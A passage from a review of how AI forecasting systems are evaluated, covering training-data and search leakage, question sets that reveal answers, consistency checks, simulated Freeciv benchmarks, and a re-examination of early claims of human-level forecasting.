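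The finding held up in several other checks. The jump was 0.087 using questions within 60 days of the cutoff and 0.061 using those within 120 days. Allowing for a gradual change in the difference between the models lowered the main estimate only to 0.074. However, Zhang and Stadie found jumps of up to 0.048 at dates without a cutoff, so something other than leakage can produce a jump more than half as large as GPT-5.5's.

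The table's estimate for GPT-5.5 at the same cutoff is lower, at 0.034, and not significant. The two control models in that test have cutoffs in January 2026, so their training data may include many of the same outcomes, which would hide some of GPT-5.5's leakage.

Zhang and Stadie call the result "a contamination footprint, not an accusation". The result does not show that OpenAI intended anything, and it does not give the inflation per question or a correction for GPT-5.5's other backtest scores. It also does not apply to GPT-5.5's forecasts of events after its training.

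### Models trained only on text up to a date

Researchers can measure leakage more directly by training similar models on text that ends at different dates. *DatedGPT* (2026) does this with twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters, whose training data end in successive years from 2013 to 2024. It compares predictions of each year's stock returns from the model whose data ended the year before with predictions from the 2024 model. For the versions trained to follow instructions, knowledge of later years raised the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, from 3.20 to 3.65.

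Later training data can change a forecast without improving it. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) therefore compares forecasts from a model trained up to the forecast date and a model trained beyond it, keeping the forecasting target, time horizon and past data the same. It then uses actual returns to check whether the change in the forecast made it more accurate, and calculates whether an investor would have gained from it.

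The main limitation of the dated models is their small size. The models in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) have up to 4 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens. They approached Gemma-3-4B and LLaMA-7B in language comprehension and common-sense reasoning, but those two are far weaker than the models in current forecasting comparisons. The dated models would therefore probably be weak controls for a model such as GPT-5.5.

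In *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar used dated models to study economic forecasts based on US Federal Reserve documents. A model given a 2021 statement may have been trained on text that reports the rise in inflation in 2022. To test for this, the researchers adapted a method from *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), which gives a model only a company's name and a date and asks which way the outcome went. For each of 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024, they gave models only the quarter and asked whether US economic growth had been above 2%.

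Each model's score is the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one. Guessing should give 0.5, but a model whose training data ended in 2011 scored 0.64 overall and about 0.6 on the quarters after 2011, which it could not have known about. Its general expectations about different dates happened to match the results fairly well. An evaluator who used 0.5 as the baseline might therefore mistake those expectations for memory. The seven modern models scored 0.66 to 0.83, and six of them clearly beat a set of dated models that could not know the answers.

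Arunkumar and colleagues then tested whether this memory improved forecasts. They used each language model to rate Federal Reserve documents on matters such as inflation risk, and added the ratings to a statistical model that estimates economic growth in the current quarter. The typical forecast error with ratings from models that could know the outcomes ranged from 0.9% higher to 3.4% lower than with ratings from the dated models. None of these differences was significant.

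The study's power analysis shows that the test had an 80% chance of detecting a reduction only if it was at least 8.8% to 13.1%, depending on the model. The 150 forecasts covered only 50 quarters, and the pandemic years had a large influence on the results. Every model with possible leakage did slightly worse than the dated models when 2021 was excluded, but at least as well when 2020 was excluded. The study is good evidence that modern models remember which periods had strong growth, but it cannot show whether that memory inflated their forecasting scores.

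They also searched the training text of OLMo-2, an open model, for Federal Reserve documents. The last one they found was from November 2, 2022, about a year before the model's stated cutoff. If the rest of the training text thins out in the same way, a regression discontinuity at the stated cutoff would test for the jump at the wrong date.

### Looking for leaked facts in a model's reasoning

The methods above estimate leakage across many questions. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, instead examine the explanation for each forecast. They split it into factual claims and use web searches to find when each one first became public. A claim counts as leaked if it first became public after the forecast date.

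The leakage rate weights each claim by its importance, because a leaked claim may have little influence on the forecast. A claim's weight is its Shapley value, which is how much it changes the prediction score on average, estimated by rerunning the model with different subsets of the claims. The leakage rate is the total weight of the leaked claims divided by the total weight of all claims, ignoring plus and minus signs. If an explanation has one leaked claim with weight 0.2 and two clean ones with weight 0.1 each, the leakage rate is 50%.

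They tested three models on 1,942 questions that resolved before all the models' cutoffs and on 827 that resolved after. In this test, they gave the models no web access and prompted them to use only information from before the forecast date.

| Model | Leakage rate, questions resolved before the cutoffs | Leakage rate, questions resolved after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
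| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The low rates on the later questions suggest that the method raises few false alarms. But the earlier and later questions came from different collections, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. The method also detects only leakage that appears in the explanation. Li and colleagues found that models can benefit from later knowledge without mentioning it, so leakage could inflate the score by much more than a detected rate of 1% suggests.

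Zhang and colleagues also compared performance on tasks with different amounts of useful evidence. In one, Qwen3.5 had to rank five companies by their stock returns over the six months from December 1, 2019, a period that included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Random ranking scores 0.5 on average. The model scored 0.704, but only 0.602 when it also had to review its answers for leaked information. On US Supreme Court cases, where earlier rulings and written arguments provide good evidence, the same review lowered the score only from 0.815 to 0.813.

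This fits the idea that leakage matters most when a forecast without it would have been poor. Zhang and colleagues interpret the fall in the stock score as the removal of false skill. But the fall could overstate the inflation, because the review may also have made the model discard legitimate knowledge. It could also understate the inflation, because the leakage rate on the stock task was still 10.3% after the review.

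## Leakage through date-restricted search

Forecasting systems usually search for news before they answer. In a backtest, the web already contains reports of the outcome, so a model can find it even if its weights contain nothing about it. Evaluators therefore try to restrict each search to pages from before the forecast date.

### How a date filter works and where it fails

Suppose an evaluator in 2026 wants a forecast, as of November 2021, of whether North Korea will launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The forecasting system writes search queries, and the evaluator's software adds a date limit to each, such as Google's "before:" operator. The search engine searches the web as it exists in 2026 and returns pages that it dates to before November 2021. The system reads the current text of these pages and gives a probability.

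Tao, Li and Fan (2026) point out in *ForecastGym* that a publication-date filter errs in two ways. It drops undated pages, even if they were publicly available at the time, and it keeps old pages that have since been rewritten. When they collected search results for 150 questions in September 2026, only 36.8% of the documents had a publication date. Of those dates, 6.7% were later than the day of collection. These were typically on previews of sports matches that carried the date of the match, and such pages often show the final score later.

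*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) identifies several ways for later information to get past a date filter. For the missile question, the results included a database first published in 2017 but updated with launches up to 2023, and a 2016 article whose text contained no later information but whose list of related articles mentioned a launch in December 2023. For a question about new NATO members, one page mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023 but gave 2020 as the date of its last update, so checking the date on the page would not have caught the leak.

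A page can also reveal an answer by omission. One question, opened in 2021, was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The date-restricted search returned a CNN timeline of conflict between the two countries that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war.

### Ranking that reflects later events

Search results can leak information even if the pages haven't changed, because today's search engine ranks the old pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020. The top result was misdated, and the next was an article about how the Electoral College works, which has little to do with that date unless one knows about the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. A search for "wuhan", limited to before December 2018, prominently returned pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Someone who looked up this city of millions in 2018 would probably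 not have seen so much about one laboratory.

These examples are only suggestive, since nobody can rerun the 2018 search engine for comparison. But they show a problem that checking pages one by one cannot solve, because each page may in fact be old.

### The audit of Google and DuckDuckGo

El Lahib and colleagues measured how often date filters fail, using 393 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments. They had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each question, set the date limit to the day the question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question from Google. They did the same with DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 questions. About a third of the pages from each search engine contained information from after the date limit.

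The language model gpt-oss-120b scored each page from 0 (no useful information from after the date limit) to 4 (the answer itself). Its prompt included the question, the date limit and the correct answer. The table shows the share of questions with at least one page at or above each score.

| At least one page with | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Later information on the topic (score 1) | 98.5% | 98.2% |
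| A weak hint (score 2) | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Major evidence about the answer (score 3) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer itself (score 4) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Two people also scored 134 of the pages. The judge's scores matched theirs on 76% of these pages when scores of 0 and 1 were counted as the same, and most disagreements were between neighboring scores. The judge gave 23 pages a 4. The people gave 18 of those a 4 and the other five a 3.

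The figures for whole questions are more sensitive to scoring errors than those for single pages, because one wrongly scored page among 100 is enough to count a question as leaked. If the judge wrongly gave a 4 to one clean page in 500, it would flag about 18% of clean questions. The judge made no such error on the 68 pages that people scored 0 or 1, but that sample is too small to rule out an error rate that low. A system that reads only a few pages per question would encounter fewer leaks than the audit found.

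### What the leaked pages did to forecasts

El Lahib and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions, using different groups of the Google pages. All the questions opened in 2025, after the model's training cutoff.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Only pages with no later information | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
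| Only pages scored 3 or 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Only pages scored 4 | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

The main comparison in the paper's abstract is 0.10 with leaked pages against 0.24 without. It shows that a model will use leaked information even though its prompt stated that the event had not yet happened. It does not show how much a typical backtest gains, because all 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, and the model read the leaked pages without the dozens of clean ones that would normally surround them. If 41% of questions gained 0.134 and the rest gained nothing, the average inflation would be 0.055, still twice the 2024 gap between superforecasters and the best model. The same model judged the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages in the same way both times.

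Tao and colleagues made a more realistic comparison. While their questions were still open, they sent queries to four commercial search services every two days and saved the results. After the outcomes were known, they reran some of the queries for 60 questions with date filters, using the three services that had a suitable one. Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast from each set of results.

| Search results | Questions whose answer was all but stated | Brier score |
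|---|---|---|
| Tavily, saved while questions were open | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, rerun with date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, rerun with date filter | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper (Google results), rerun with date filter | 43% | 0.194 |

The 10% in the first row is mostly false alarms and answers that were already public, so readers can use it to judge how far to discount the other percentages. The two Tavily rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same questions, queries and search service. The filtered rerun improved the score by 0.087. The other two rows also reflect differences between the services, and Serper's score was not significantly better than the score with the saved Tavily results. Of the 60 questions, 44 were about sports and culture, where results appear online quickly, so other topics may leak less.

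These leaks appeared within weeks, and they build up over time. In El Lahib and colleagues' audit, about 46% of the pages Google returned contained later information when the date limit was in 2021, compared with 27% when it was in 2025. A recent forecast date therefore reduces leakage but does not remove it.

### Having a model screen the pages

The evaluator can have another language model read each page and discard any that contains information from after the forecast date. Murphy combines this with a search engine's date filter. He also limits his system's data tools to dates before the forecast and blocks the websites that will settle the question.

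Screening misses some leaks, and Paleka and colleagues explain that it can bias the evidence even when it catches them all. Suppose a journalist predicted in May that a merger would go through, and the publisher updated the page in July when the merger collapsed. A forecaster in May would have read the wrong prediction. The screen removes the whole page because of the update, so the backtested system avoids a mistake it might have made in May and looks better than it is.

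A screen with access to the outcome can create the opposite bias, because removing correct predictions makes a system look worse. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, describe a case in which the filter in Agentic Time Machine, a backtesting system, withheld a legitimate forecast of award nominations because it matched the outcome. The forecast had been published two days before the announcement. According to *OracleProto* (2026), the developers of another system, AIA Forecaster, had a judge read each finished forecast together with the outcome, then dropped the forecasts it flagged. This could distort the results if the judge is more likely to flag confident forecasts that turned out to be right.

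Wang and colleagues' reviewer is given the page and the forecast date, but not the question or its answer. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages because it found later information in them. It also withheld pages whose timing it could not establish, so some legitimate evidence was lost. Wang and colleagues also had the same model review 3,087 pages twice, once with less reasoning and once with more. Only 14 pages, or 0.5%, passed the review with less reasoning but failed the one with more. If that were the true rate of missed leaks and the leaks were spread evenly, a system that retrieved 20 pages per question would retrieve a leaked page on about one question in ten. The true rate could be higher, because this figure excludes leaks that the model missed both times.

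### Saving the pages in advance

Evaluators can avoid later edits by saving pages before the outcome exists. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) provides tens of thousands of saved web pages for each of hundreds of questions. Its developer, FutureSearch, says the third edition has 2,386 questions. But saving pages does not prevent ranking bias. Wang and colleagues note that the benchmark's search tool ranks results with live Google search and then drops any page outside the collection, so pages that became important later can still come first.

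Tao and colleagues avoid ranking bias by saving search results in the order the services returned them, but this means a model cannot run its own searches. Scores on saved pages also depend heavily on the search service. Switching services changed Gemini's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the four models they compared on the same pages differed by only 0.027.

A single date-restricted news index can cover many questions. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds one from 18.8 million articles in CC-News, a public archive of news pages. It dates each article by the publication or modification date in its metadata, and uses the date the archive saved the page only if there is no other. An article whose text was updated after its listed date can therefore get through. Wang and colleagues use the same archive but date each page by when the archive saved it. A page saved before the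 forecast date cannot contain later information, but this rule excludes some articles that were already public and not yet saved.

Wang and colleagues also deal with ranking bias by using a simple keyword search called BM25. BM25 ranks a page higher the more often it contains the query's words, especially words that are rare in the collection. They calculate how rare each word is from documents saved before the forecast date, so later events cannot affect the ranking. Paleka and colleagues suggest a similar keyword method, or an older language model for matching queries to pages, but warn that the search results may be much worse. In Tao and colleagues' test, Gemini scored 0.249 when it searched its saved pages with BM25 and 0.227 when it read all of them, but the difference was not significant.

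A news index also misses many company and government pages. Wang and colleagues tested eight models on the same questions with either their news archive, which also held some old versions of Wikipedia articles, or screened web search. The models' Brier scores were better with web search, by roughly 0.008 on average. They conclude that leaks that the screening missed account for at most this difference. That is plausible, particularly because web search helped most in health, technology and culture, where news coverage is less complete. But if the archive held useful articles that web search did not find, leakage could have added more than 0.008.

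### Hindcast

Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) used Reddit instead of news in *Hindcast*. Their archive contains about 18.3 million posts and comments from 20 forums, dated January 2024 to January 2026. Each post or comment has an exact creation time, and every search or lookup excludes anything created on or after the forecast date. They tested nine small open models on 216 resolved Polymarket questions. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight models, and the largest relative gain was from 0.234 to 0.179.

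These gains are probably too large because of how Ye and colleagues chose the questions. For each candidate question, a language model searched the archive and rated how strongly the posts supported the outcome that later occurred. Ye and colleagues kept only the questions with strong evidence. This is like testing whether polls predict elections by using only elections that the polls got right. The dates of the posts are sound, but the selection of questions relied on knowledge of the outcomes.

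The archive may also contain a little information from after the forecast date. It keeps only posts with a score of at least 5 from readers' votes, and some of those votes may have been cast later.

Even on these favorable questions, searching sometimes hurt accuracy. Most of the entertainment questions asked whether a song would reach number one on the Billboard chart, and nearly all resolved No. Models without the archive usually said No, but models that searched it found excited fans and moved towards Yes. Across eight models, searching changed answers from correct to wrong 31 more times than from wrong to correct.

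### Whether scores on saved pages match live scores

Wildman and colleagues report that their saved pages can produce results "comparable" to those from forecasting with the live internet on questions that were still open. This is encouraging, but they would need an equivalence test to show that the scores are equal.

*FinForesight* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared backtests with live forecasts in finance. The backtests covered events after each model's training cutoff and used three levels of control: ordinary search, search limited by the pages' dates and saved versions, and the same limits plus a language model that rejected doubtful pages. Stronger controls brought the backtest scores closer to the live ones, as one would expect if leakage had inflated the backtest scores. However, the backtests and live forecasts covered different events, so a difference in difficulty could also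 have widened or narrowed the gap.

A direct test would run the same fixed model on the same questions twice, first live and later with the saved pages. If the two sets of forecasts typically differed by 10 percentage points, the test would need about 780 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an inflation of 0.01.

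## Question sets that give away their answers

The choice of questions for a backtest can reveal their answers, because whoever chooses them can already see how events turned out. This can happen even if the model's training data, its search results and the text of the questions give nothing away.

### Open-ended questions that have already resolved

In 2021, somebody could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. She died in 2022, so the question resolved No, and a researcher building a backtest in 2025 would find it among the resolved questions. Had she been alive in 2025, the question would have been open and the researcher would have left it out. A model that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can therefore deduce that the answer is No without knowing anything about her health.

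Paleka and colleagues, who give this example, call the problem logical leakage. It also occurs in the other direction. For example, the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can only resolve early as Yes.

Suppose a forecasting site has 1,000 questions about whether events will happen within ten years, and each event has a 2% chance of happening each year. The correct forecast is 18%. After one year, about 20 of the events have happened and the other 980 questions are still open. A backtest on resolved questions contains only those 20, all with the answer Yes. A forecaster who correctly said 18% has a Brier score of 0.67 on them, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, while a model that always answers Yes scores 0. People who forecast when the questions opened suffer the same penalty, so the selection can make a model look better than people when it is not.

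Halawi and colleagues' 2024 test set, the basis of an early claim of near-human forecasting, consisted of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, whatever their deadlines. Any question with a later deadline must therefore have resolved early, which can reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions were of this kind. In PROPHET, a 2025 benchmark, the share was at least 10%. If a model would otherwise have had a Brier score of 0.25 on these questions, deducing all their answers would improve its average by about 0.01 on the first set and 0.025 on the second. The second improvement is close to the 2024 gap between superforecasters and the best model. Nobody has shown that any model deduced answers this way.

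Even a few questions that resolved before a dataset's cutoff but had later deadlines can distort measured calibration. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) examined 2,018 Metaculus questions that had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 had later deadlines, including one on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including them raised the share of events that happened, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points, which made forecasters appear to underestimate the likelihood of events more than they did.

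The remedy is to keep a question only if every possible answer could have been verified by the time of the test. For most questions, this means the deadline must have passed, even if the event happened long before it. The question about the Queen failed this rule in 2025 but passes it now.

The rule leaves fewer questions, especially long-range ones. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) kept only questions from Metaculus and Manifold that were due to resolve, and did resolve, between May 1 and August 15, 2024. This left just over 500, of which 242 passed a quality check. For long-range questions, Lehmann recommends asking forecasters how likely the event is in each year, so that evaluators can score the forecasts for years that have passed.

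### Questions written from news reports

Evaluators can get more questions by having a language model write them from news published after the forecast date, though newspapers mostly report things that happened. A report that schools in Nevada are closing this week can become a question, but few newspapers would report that schools in Washington are staying open. A model with information about where the questions came from can do well by answering Yes.

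The details in a question can also give away its answer. A news-based benchmark by Dai, Teehan and Ren includes questions about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, and whether a recall of apple juice will grow to 133,500 cases. Hardly anyone would have asked these questions beforehand, and a sensible forecaster would have given both a very low probability, but both resolved Yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the benchmark's questions are too specific in this way, though they call this judgment subjective.

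Other questions never get written. In 2024, someone might have asked what a company's revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025. If the company closed early that year, the answer is zero. But newspapers rarely write about a company after it has closed, so a model that writes questions from news articles is unlikely to produce this one. A forecaster that assumes every company will survive therefore looks better than it is.

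Some evaluators add copies of the questions with names or other details changed so that the answer becomes No. This makes the answers more balanced, but the questions are still too specific.

### What a small classifier learned from the questions

To measure how much the questions reveal about their answers, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to choose answers using only the question and the answer options. Its original training ended before the events in the questions, and they then trained it on earlier questions and tested it on later ones. They balanced the yes-or-no questions so that always giving the same answer would be right half the time.

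| Questions | Accuracy by chance | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dai, Teehan and Ren, four choices | 25% | up to 80% |
| Same method with a newer model and better prompts, four choices | 25% | 55% |
| Manifold, yes or no | 50% | 59% |
| Metaculus, yes or no | 50% | 55% |

A classifier can also learn patterns that are not leaks. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a question asks whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months, the answer is almost always No, because such institutions are slow. That pattern would be just as useful for live forecasting, and it may explain some of the classifier's small advantage on Metaculus and Manifold. Scoring 80% on four-choice questions is much harder to explain without clues from hindsight.

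### Better automatic questions

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that need a short answer, such as who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025. A bias towards Yes doesn't help with these. One language model wrote about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles. Another rejected 60% of them, mostly because the article did not clearly settle the answer, and then chose the best question from each article. Over 40% of the chosen questions contained the answer, although the prompt had forbidden this. Rewriting or rejecting questions fixed about 90% of these cases, and a search for the exact answer caught the rest.

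Chandak and colleagues trained forecasting models on the about 52,000 questions that remained after further filtering. When they trained a model on unfiltered questions instead, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. For a separate test set, they kept 302 of 1,000 questions. As one step in making it, they searched for the earliest date on which each answer was known, because newspapers report some events late.

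Questions of this kind can still reveal that something happened. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) used a refined version of the method to produce 330 questions about the first three months of 2026. The best system, based on GPT-5.5, got only 25% right. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost points because it often forecast that nothing would happen, for example "no new appointment". That can be a sensible forecast beforehand, but it will rarely be the right answer to a question written from a report of an appointment.

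Writing questions before the events happen avoids hindsight. Bosse and colleagues did this around the start of October 2025, for events due between October 15 and December 31. AI agents with web access drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and company revenue forecasts. Other agents checked whether the questions were worthwhile, unambiguous and possible to resolve automatically, and 1,499 remained after filtering and deduplication.

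An expert then checked 100 of the resolved questions. Three should have been annulled, which suggests a rate of about 4%, compared with about 8% for Metaculus historically. The automatic system had resolved four of the 100 wrongly. About 29% of all the questions resolved Yes, so forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.21. The models scored between 0.179 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 0.134 (Gemini 3 Pro), and the more capable ones did better. Gemini 3 Pro's score is partly a backtest because the model came out after October. It forecast from research that GPT-5 had done in October, with a false date in its prompt.

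This method produces many varied questions, but evaluators still had to wait over three months for the results. The outcomes are also not independent. The set included 121 questions about diplomacy over the war in Gaza and 61 about Iran's nuclear program. At least two questions were about a US government shutdown, which also stopped the publication of data needed to resolve another question. Bosse and colleagues had a model compare pairs of questions on the same topic, and it rated only 2% of the pairs as quite similar. That comparison covers only what the questions ask, and two very different questions can depend on the same event.

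### Checking forecasts without outcomes

If a model gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, at least one forecast is wrong, and this is clear before the outcome is known. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues designed ten checks for such contradictions. They measured the size of each contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

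Suppose the model gives probability a to an event and b to its opposite. The trader moves these to p and 1 − p, choosing p so that the profit is the same whatever happens. In a market based on the logarithmic score, that profit is

−2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)].

The profit is zero when the forecasts a and b add up to 1. For forecasts of 50% and 60%, p is 45% and the profit is about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing a check. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed this check on 58% of the questions from forecasting sites.

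They then tested whether more consistent models were also more accurate, using 12 to 14 versions of eight models. The table shows correlations between the size of the contradictions and the Brier score. A positive correlation means that more consistent models tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of A and B equals the chance of A times the chance of B given A | 0.92 | 0.71 |
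| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| The chance of "A or B" fits the chances of A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The first check looks promising because it did well on both sets of questions, but there were only a dozen forecasters. Even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.49 would run from about −0.1 to 0.8. The correlation may also arise because more capable models do better at both tasks. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, not far below those for the ten checks combined.

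Consistency also does not guarantee accuracy. A model that answers 50% to everything passes several of the consistency checks. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to remove contradictions from GPT-5.1's forecasts on 1,587 ForecastBench questions. A language model without special training removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4.0% worse. A model trained to reconcile the forecasts by reading the reasoning behind them improved the score by 9.3%, although it left 10–18% of the inconsistency.

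*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did very well on two simple checks, so such checks may no longer separate good models from each other.

Consistency checks are most useful for questions about the distant future. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues released 3,000 checks based on questions that resolve in 2028, so evaluators can compare models now. But the evidence that consistency correlates with accuracy comes from questions that resolved between May and August 2024, and the correlation may not hold for forecasts made years ahead.

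### Simulated worlds

Evaluators can generate the events to be forecast by running a simulation. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, used Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations build cities, develop technology and fight. They gave models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked about turns 90 to 270. For example, they might ask whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The forecasts were then scored against what happened in the game. The outcome of a newly generated game cannot be in a model's training data or on the web, and because the questions come from fixed templates, nobody can choose them with hindsight.

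The benchmark has 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 about quantities. Lee and colleagues had complete results for nine models. These models made few mistakes when asked about facts already in the reports, so they could read the reports. On the yes-or-no forecasts, their Brier scores ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their average score worsened from 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for forecasts 210 turns ahead, which is worse than always answering 50%.

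The 4,655 questions come from only 11 games. If the score differences within each game had a correlation of 0.1, the set would be equivalent to about 108 independent questions. Adding more games would be an easy fix. Lee and colleagues also suggest replaying each game many times from the same point and scoring forecasts against how often the event happens. With 100 replays, the noise from chance outcomes would fall by a factor of ten, which no real-world test can achieve.

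It is less clear whether skill at forecasting Freeciv carries over to real events. Across 30 models, scores on the simulated questions had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions. Their correlation with an index of general AI capability was slightly higher, at 0.48, so the simulation may mostly measure general ability.

*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger Freeciv benchmark with 475 games and tests 11 models. It reports correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 with real-world forecasting leaderboards, but each comparison covers only four to six models. With five models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.79 runs from about −0.3 to almost 1. The pooled correlation was 0.73, about the same as the benchmark's correlation of 0.76 with a general capability index.

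Simulations can also test forecasts about cause and effect. Li, Yu and colleagues changed a saved game, for example by adding money to a civilization's treasury, and compared what followed with an unchanged copy. Most models predicted the direction of the effects better than chance, but nearly all estimated the size so badly that predicting no effect would have been more accurate. They also reacted about as strongly to irrelevant changes as to relevant ones. GLM-5.3, which forecast quantities best in the main version of the test, did no better than chance at inferring the civilizations' hidden traits.

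Neither benchmark can yet show how models compare with skilled human forecasters. *CivWorldBench* had no human participants. In a pilot for *ForecastBench-Sim*, ten members of the public answered 24 questions about quantities. Their average forecast had an error score of 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 for spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

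## The first claims of human-level forecasting and their re-examination

Researchers made the early claims of human-level forecasting in 2024 and 2025, when many of these problems were less well known. Paleka and colleagues, who documented many of them, say they have not proved that any published result was inflated. For each paper, it therefore matters whether a fault is known to have changed the result or only could have done so.

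Earlier tests had found that language models forecast much worse than people. *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (2023) reports GPT-4's results in a Metaculus tournament that ended in October 2023. On 23 yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 did worse than the human crowd and did not significantly beat a constant forecast of 50%. Two papers with more favorable conclusions followed in February 2024.

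### A news-reading system against the crowd

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, backtested a system on 914 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, Polymarket, Manifold and two smaller platforms. The questions opened in June 2023 or later, after the models' stated training cutoffs, and resolved by January 2024. In this system, one language model writes search queries and another rates and summarizes the articles. Two versions of GPT-4 then read the 15 most relevant summaries, and the system combines six of their forecasts. The researchers had trained one version on examples of reasoning that led to better forecasts than the crowd's.

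The system forecast each question on up to five dates between its opening and its deadline. Halawi and colleagues chose these dates without using the date the question resolved, because knowing that a question resolved early can reveal its answer.

The system's Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd and 0.208 for GPT-4 without news. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the system closed about 70% of the gap between that baseline and the crowd, while GPT-4 alone closed about 40%.

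Halawi and colleagues give a standard error of 0.003 for each score and warn that it is probably too small because it treats all forecasts as independent. There were about four forecasts per question, so the true standard errors could be twice as large. Even then, the crowd's lead would be about 3.5 standard errors, before counting the precision gained by scoring the system and the crowd on the same questions. The system was therefore fairly clearly worse than the crowd.

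Halawi and colleagues also reported that the system beat the crowd when it forecast selectively. It forecast only when the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the date was one of the first three, and the search had found at least five relevant articles. On the 22% of forecasts that qualified, the system scored 0.240 and the crowd 0.247. They call this lead significant because it is more than 1.5 standard errors, but the usual threshold is 1.96, and their standard errors are probably too small. Both scores are also only slightly better than the 0.25 that forecasting 50% on every question would score.

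They had chosen the conditions using 840 earlier questions, which they kept separate from the test. When the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the system led by 0.047 on the earlier questions but by only 0.002 on the test questions. Some of the drop is probably the winner's curse, since they had also tuned the system on the earlier questions. The newer GPT-4 version may also have learned some of the earlier outcomes in training, since those questions had all resolved before June 2023 and its knowledge was about two years more recent than the other version's.

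The test had two possible leaks. The system searched for old news by date, and at least 3.8% of the questions had deadlines that could reveal their answers. Nobody has shown that either leak changed the score. Both would normally help the system, so they cannot explain why it scored worse than the crowd, but they could have made the gap look smaller than it was.

In September 2024, researchers at FutureSearch criticized Halawi and colleagues' paper and three others. They disclosed a conflict of interest, because FutureSearch develops AI forecasting systems and much of its work would become obsolete if simple prompts could beat humans. They considered Halawi and colleagues' paper by far the best of the four and objected mainly to how it described its result. The paper treats a difference of more than 0.02 as a large margin when it compares models with a constant forecast of 50%. The crowd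 beat the system by 0.03, yet the conclusion describes the system as forecasting "at near human levels".

### Thirty-one questions and a claim of equivalence

In the other paper from February 2024, *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) tested whether a group of language models could forecast as well as a group of people. Between October 2023 and January 2024, they gave 12 models 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. They asked each model three times within 48 hours of a question's opening and took the median of all the answers. They recorded the human median at about the same time. The outcomes could not have leaked, because the models answered before they were known.

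The models' median scored 0.20 and the human median 0.19, a difference far from significant (p = 0.85). Schoenegger and colleagues wrote in one version of their preprint's title that the models "match" human accuracy, and in the abstract they called the two crowds "statistically equivalent".

That claim rested on an equivalence test with a margin of 0.081, about three times the 2024 gap between superforecasters and the best model. A forecaster who was wrong by 28 percentage points on every question would score 0.081. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, only 0.06 worse than the human crowd. That difference is within the margin, so a forecaster who always gave that answer could have counted as equal to the crowd.

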